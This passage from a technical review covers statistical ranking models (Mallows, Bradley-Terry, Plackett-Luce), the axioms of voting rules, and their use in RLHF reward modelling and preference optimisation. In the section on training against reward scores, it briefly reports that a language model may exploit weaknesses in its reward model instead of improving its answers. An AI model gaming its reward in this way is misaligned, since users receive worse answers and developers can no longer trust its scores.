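With enough data, the choice between these rules may not matter. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that if votes come from a Mallows model, Kemeny and both most-probable-winner rules almost surely elect the true best alternative as the number of voters grows. The rules disagree in the long run only if the truth can be cyclic. In simulations with one cyclic truth over five alternatives, the winner under Condorcet's model differed from Kemeny's in about 30% of elections at φ = 0.1 and 0.5, and in about 10% at φ = 0.9.

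### The case for each winner

In the five-voter example, majorities prefer a to b (3–2), a to c (3–2) and b to c (5–0). If we break the rankings into pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, b comes first. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the wins the model predicts for each alternative equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} = \text{wins of } i,$$

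where n is the number of comparisons between i and j. If all pairs have the same number of comparisons, a higher weight always means more predicted wins, so the fitted order is the order of total wins. When people submit full rankings, total wins are the same as Borda scores. Here b has 7, a has 6 and c has 2. The fitted model gives b a 58% chance of beating a, although 60% of the voters prefer a. Fitting Plackett-Luce to the full rankings also puts b first, with weights of about 5.3 for b, 3.2 for a and 1.5 for c.

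The case for a is that it beats each rival by majority vote. If the group chose b, three of the five members would prefer to switch to a. The choice of b also depends on c being on the list, since without c, a wins 3–2. All five ballots rank c directly below b, as they would if c were a slightly worse copy of b. If c is such a copy, b's supporters could win the election by nominating it.

The case for b is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank a last. Its average position is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for a. If c is a real alternative and not a copy, the two voters who place it between b and a probably prefer b more strongly than the three who place a just above b prefer a. The Borda count may also be less sensitive to errors in the votes. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) conjectures that it is the most stable method among those that never elect an alternative that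 loses to every other. But with only five voters, neither result is secure. If one voter swapped two neighboring alternatives, b could beat a by majority, or a could tie with b on the Borda count.

### Axioms for models fitted to comparisons

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), asked which axioms maximum likelihood satisfies when people compare pairs. Their results cover a broad class of random utility models, including Bradley-Terry and the version with normal noise. They found that maximum likelihood meets two conditions:

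- **Pareto optimality, in a version for comparisons.** Suppose a beats b more often than b beats a. Suppose also that, against every other alternative, a has more wins and fewer losses than b. Then a's estimated value is at least as high as b's. If it were lower, swapping the two values would fit the data better.
- **Monotonicity.** Adding a win for a over b never lowers a, or raises b, relative to any other alternative.

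The rule fails two other properties. One, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the researchers' counterexample, a beats both b and c by 3–2, and b beats c by 10–1. The majority ranking is abc, but both models put b first. Among random three-alternative datasets whose majorities form a ranking, Bradley-Terry failed in 16.6% of cases and the normal model in 17.8%. Real data are not spread evenly over all possibilities, so the failure rate in practice could be quite different.

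Separability requires that if two datasets each put a above c, the combined dataset does too. Suppose a beats c by 6–4 in both. In the first, c also beats b by 100–1, and in the second, b beats a by 100–1. Each dataset alone puts a above c. Together, they contain strong evidence for c over b and b over a, which outweighs the slight preference for a over c.

Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider these failures pathological. They see the first as a trade-off, because the model follows a strong preference on one pair by overriding a narrow majority on another. They also point out that among voting rules for full rankings, only those that award points by position, such as the Borda count, satisfy separability, and none of these satisfies majority consistency. Still, they accept that the examples may show where random utility models are unsuitable. The models do seem unsuitable for an election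 in which people have been promised majority rule.

The positive results are also more limited than they may sound. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), one reviewer gave an example where a beats b by 100–1 but the Pareto condition doesn't apply, because a third alternative has beaten a 100 times and b only 99. Another disputed the claim that monotonicity gives people an incentive to participate. If a game involves more luck than the model assumes, a highly rated player can expect to lose rating points by playing a weak opponent.

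### Finding the truth or settling a disagreement

Whether a or b should win depends partly on what the votes are for. Azari Soufiani and colleagues distinguish between making an objectively correct decision and reaching a compromise between people who want different things. Pivato (2013), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, calls the first view epistemic. In this view, there is a correct choice, each voter receives a noisy signal of it, and the group tries to make the best guess. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, showed that only some common voting rules can be interpreted this way if voters' errors are independent.

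If the five voters are estimating which of three bridges is strongest, at least some of them are wrong, and φ describes how often people make mistakes. One can estimate φ from past judgements and use it to choose between a and b. More voters also help. At φ = 0.8, five votes favor b, but ten votes in the same proportions favor a. If the five are instead choosing a restaurant and like different food, there may be no true ranking, and so no mistakes for φ to describe. More votes would measure their disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

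A large sample can help tell the two situations apart. If 5,000 people voted in the same proportions, neither model would fit. A Mallows model centered on abc predicts more agreement on a over c than on b over c, but only 60% of voters prefer a to c, while all of them prefer b to c. Bradley-Terry predicts that 78% prefer a to c. Two groups with different preferences would explain the votes much better, and combining those preferences into one ranking would then be a question of fairness as well as statistics.

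Researchers often pool many people's comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a 2020 project in which Freedman and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to all the answers. Pooling makes the estimates more precise, but it treats moral disagreement between workers as if it were one person's inconsistency. In a 2019 project on distributing donated food, Lee and colleagues instead fitted a separate model to each stakeholder and combined the predictions with the Borda count. This uses the noise model only for each person's own inconsistency, as intended, but someone still has to justify the voting rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that even social choice theorists cannot agree on which rule is best.

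## The book's reception and its bearing on AI trained from human feedback

Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents from human comparisons two years before Xia's book appeared, and OpenAI applied the idea to its language model InstructGPT three years after. The publisher says Xia's book is about systems that learn from people's data to "help humans make efficient, effective, and timely decisions". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect similar data but use it to train the system itself.

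Recent papers on training AI from human feedback use many of the book's methods, but that isn't evidence that the book influenced them, because the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models are decades older and researchers can learn rank-breaking from the original papers. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) cites two papers that Xia co-wrote, the 2013 one on the method of moments and the 2014 one on rank-breaking, but not the book. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking without citing any of Xia's work, and takes a key result about rank-breaking from a 2025 paper by Han and Xu.

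Han and Xu also contributed to a newer survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). It concentrates on the case where the number of alternatives grows along with the number of comparisons, and it includes AI alignment among the applications. That case is closer to RLHF than ranking ten kinds of sushi is, because a language model can always produce another response.

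### The reward model as a Bradley-Terry fit

RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard form of the reward model:

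$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the prompt x added and the reward r in place of the value θ. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and a person preferred the second answer. Each such choice adds one term to the likelihood.

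In the models covered so far, each alternative usually has its own parameter. A reward model instead calculates a response's value from the text. A neural network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. If the network stays fixed, finding the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared. Developers often train the whole network instead.

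A separate parameter for each response would not work here, because a response that nobody had compared would get no score and, by Ford's condition, a response with only one comparison would have no finite estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a smooth network tends to keep the estimates finite and to give similar responses similar rewards. The 2013 elicitation model of Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia partly addressed this problem by using attributes such as the price of a kind of sushi. A reward model has to learn its own attributes, and their quality limits the quality of its scores for new responses.

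Comparisons determine only differences in value, and only between alternatives that they connect, either directly or through other alternatives. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's.

### Training against the scores

Estimating the values of ten kinds of sushi does not change the sushi. In RLHF, the language model changes in response to the scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength τ, the ideal result is

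$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where π is the probability of a response after training and π_ref is its probability before.

Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. The fitted rewards then differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The trained model gives the first response 60% of the time with τ = 1 and 98% of the time with τ = 0.1. The second result is good if the 40% who preferred the other response made a mistake, but bad if they wanted something different. An error of 0.41 in the reward model would have the same effect, even if people were evenly divided.

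### Pooling people who disagree

RLHF methods generally assume that people's answers are noisy reflections of one true reward function. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should instead treat combining people's judgments as a social choice problem.

One of their examples has 23 voters. Four rank abc, four acb, nine bca, four cab and two cba. The majorities form a cycle, with a beating b by 12–11, b beating c by 13–10, and c beating a by 15–8. Three well-known voting rules elect three different winners:

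| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | points for each alternative ranked lower | cba |
| Instant runoff | repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places | abc |
| Ranked pairs | here, ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | bca |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, so it would give c the highest reward. A developer who fits this model is therefore choosing the Borda count as a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

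Conitzer and colleagues also ask what the alternatives should be. In most RLHF, each alternative is a single response to a prompt. On a controversial question, any one answer will leave out relevant considerations, so people might instead choose among probability distributions over answers. A voting rule could also select several answers, which the system could present as a list.

If each comparison comes from an unknown person, Zhao and Xia's result on mixtures applies, and developers cannot identify two groups that disagree from the data. They can avoid this problem by recording who made each comparison and asking each person for several, or by collecting longer rankings.

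### When a reward model overrules everyone

Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when each alternative can have any value. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. In that setting, Bradley-Terry and most other commonly used convex losses, including hinge and exponential loss, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

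The proof uses three responses and a near copy of each. The table gives a numerical version. Three people weight the two features by 1 and 4, and two people weight them by −1 and 0. The last column is the Bradley-Terry fit to all their pairwise preferences, with weights of about 0.22 and 0.09.

| Response | Features | Value to the three | Value to the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
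| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five people prefer c′ to c, but the reward model scores c higher. c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second. Three of them prefer c′ because they care a lot about the second feature, and the other two prefer it because they dislike the first. Nobody in the group matches the fitted weights, which describe someone who likes the first feature and cares little about the second. The fit also fails majority consistency, since the three are a majority and their ranking puts c′ above c.

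One possible solution is to fit the model to majority preferences instead of individual ones. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency, but they prove that with linear rewards, any rule that uses only the majority result for each pair sometimes violates Pareto optimality. They therefore designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by majority vote, but considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences and that some linear reward can produce.

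How much this matters in practice depends on the features. A large network trained end to end may be flexible enough to rank c′ above c. The majority problem is harder to avoid because it arises even with unrestricted rewards, as in the earlier five-voter example.

### One label per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well if it violates such basic axioms. They answer that in practice, usually at most one person labels each comparison, so each labeled pair is decided 1–0. They show that under this condition, the reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest reward to any response that beats all the others.

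The reason is clearest when people have compared every pair of responses once. Bradley-Terry ranks responses by total wins, which in this case is the number of others each one beats, as in Copeland's rule. Because every result is 1–0, no lopsided result can outweigh a narrow one.

But the majority in this theorem is a majority of the labels, and with one label per pair, that is one person's choice. Suppose 60% of the population prefers a to b and 60% prefers a to c. If a different random person labels each pair, both labels favor a only 36% of the time. The reward model will match the labels and often get the population's favorite wrong. Training on many similar prompts would average out some of this noise, but the model would then be combining conflicting labels again, which the guarantee for 1–0 results does not cover.

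For data with several labels per comparison, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the five-voter example, this would change the winner from b to a. But a 3–2 vote would then count the same as a 5–0 vote, so the reward model could not learn that people care more about one choice than the other. They also show that RLHF fails a separate requirement of fairness between groups, which they call group preference matching.

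### Using the strength of a preference

Kaufmann and colleagues make use of the information that majority voting discards. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be, then fits a Plackett-Luce model in which the alternatives are the comparisons themselves. If s is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected response, the probability that comparison 1 ranks above comparison 2 is part of

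$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from an artificial item with a score of zero, which always ranks last. This item pushes both gaps to be positive, so that the preferred response gets the higher reward. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Breaking the ranking into pairs gives the usual Bradley-Terry terms plus, for each pair of comparisons, a term that favors a larger gap where the preference was stronger.

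The researchers tested several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labeled each comparison. Agreement among the four worked best, improving the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. People's ratings of their preferences as clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time, the signal that inspired the method's name, performed poorly, perhaps because workers also had to explain their choices.

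The 30% saving is in the number of comparisons, not labels. Measuring agreement takes several labels per comparison, so a developer who now buys one label for each would need to spend more or compare fewer responses. The experiment also did not use the reward model to train a language model.

### Rankings instead of pairs

InstructGPT's developers asked people to rank several responses and then split each ranking into all its pairs, which is full rank-breaking. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) tested whether language models learn more from whole rankings than from pairs. They built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the Bradley-Terry model by adjusting the language model's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. They replaced Bradley-Terry with either Plackett-Luce or their own 2022 top-weighted version of the Mallows model.

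In this Mallows model, the probability of choosing a response depends only on how many better ones are available. With three responses and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, no matter how close in quality the responses are.

The researchers generated responses to a standard set of prompts and had an existing reward model rank the responses, so they collected no new human judgments. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards. The table gives its win rates in percent against reference answers on two benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Top two" means the data identify the best and second-best of five responses.

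| Model and data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO), one pair | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Bradley-Terry (DPO), all pairs from top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, one pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Breaking the top-two lists into pairs gave worse results than using a single pair. This is surprising because the pairs compare first and second place each with everything ranked below it, a choice that gives consistent estimates under Plackett-Luce. But Plackett-Luce assumes random noise in the rankings, and that assumption probably fails here because a reward model sorts responses by a fixed score.

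The choice of ranking model mattered at least as much as the extra data, since Mallows with one pair did slightly better than Plackett-Luce with the top two on both unadjusted measures. Mallows with the top two beat ordinary DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval but by only 0.7 after the adjustment for length, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers. SimPO, an existing method, did better than either on the adjusted measure, with 44.2%. On another base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO also scored higher on Arena-Hard, by 19.3% to 16.9%.

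### How the choice of pairs shapes the reward

Many developers sample N responses to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with a random loser or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what Bradley-Terry learns from such pairs if the judge always identifies the best response correctly. The result is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random sample. With many possible responses, the learned reward is then approximately

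$$r(y) = (N-1)\ln F(y) + \text{constant},$$

where F is the share of sampled responses that are no better than y.

The fitted model orders the responses correctly, but the size of the gaps between their scores depends on N. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, it gives the better one a 64% chance of winning when N = 2 and a 91% chance when N = 5, even though people's preferences are the same. Since RLHF uses the size of these gaps as well as the order of the responses, changing how developers collect data can change the final model's behavior. When the loser comes from the same N responses, there is no such formula, and an unrestricted reward model would widen the gaps indefinitely. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the corresponding independent case as N grows.

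The difference comes from the judges' accuracy. If judges instead choose according to Plackett-Luce, pairing the winner with a random loser from the same set gives the correct weights for any N.

A larger N makes each comparison more decisive but leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main expense.

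### How many rankings are enough

Alovisetti and colleagues compare full rankings with choices of a single winner. Their results cover any random utility model with independent, log-concave noise, which includes both Gumbel and normal noise. They ask how many observations it takes to recover the order of a fixed list with high probability, ignoring mistakes between alternatives whose values differ by less than ε. If V is a limit on the variance of the noise, the worst-case requirements grow as follows, apart from logarithmic factors:

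$$\text{full rankings: } \frac{V}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{winners only: } \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

P_min is the probability that the least popular alternative wins. Weak alternatives seldom win, so it takes many choices to find out which of two is better. With Plackett-Luce weights of 5, 3 and 2, P_min is 0.2 and the second expression is five times the first. With ten alternatives, the second expression is at least ten times the first, because the least popular alternative cannot win more than a tenth of the time.

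For full rankings, their algorithm breaks each ranking into all its pairs and estimates how often each alternative beats every other. It requires V but not the shape of the noise, because when the noise is independent and has the same shape for every alternative, the better alternative in any pair wins more than half the time.

These results favor full rankings. In the hotel study by Zhao and colleagues, ranking ten hotels cost only 1.6 times as much as picking the best. But like the hiring simulation, the theory assumes that people rank the bottom of a list as reliably as the top. It also assumes that the goal is to order the whole list, while language-model developers mostly care about the top. When Tang and Feng extended their lists from the top two of five responses to the top three or four, AlpacaEval scores fell slightly and Arena-Hard scores barely changed.
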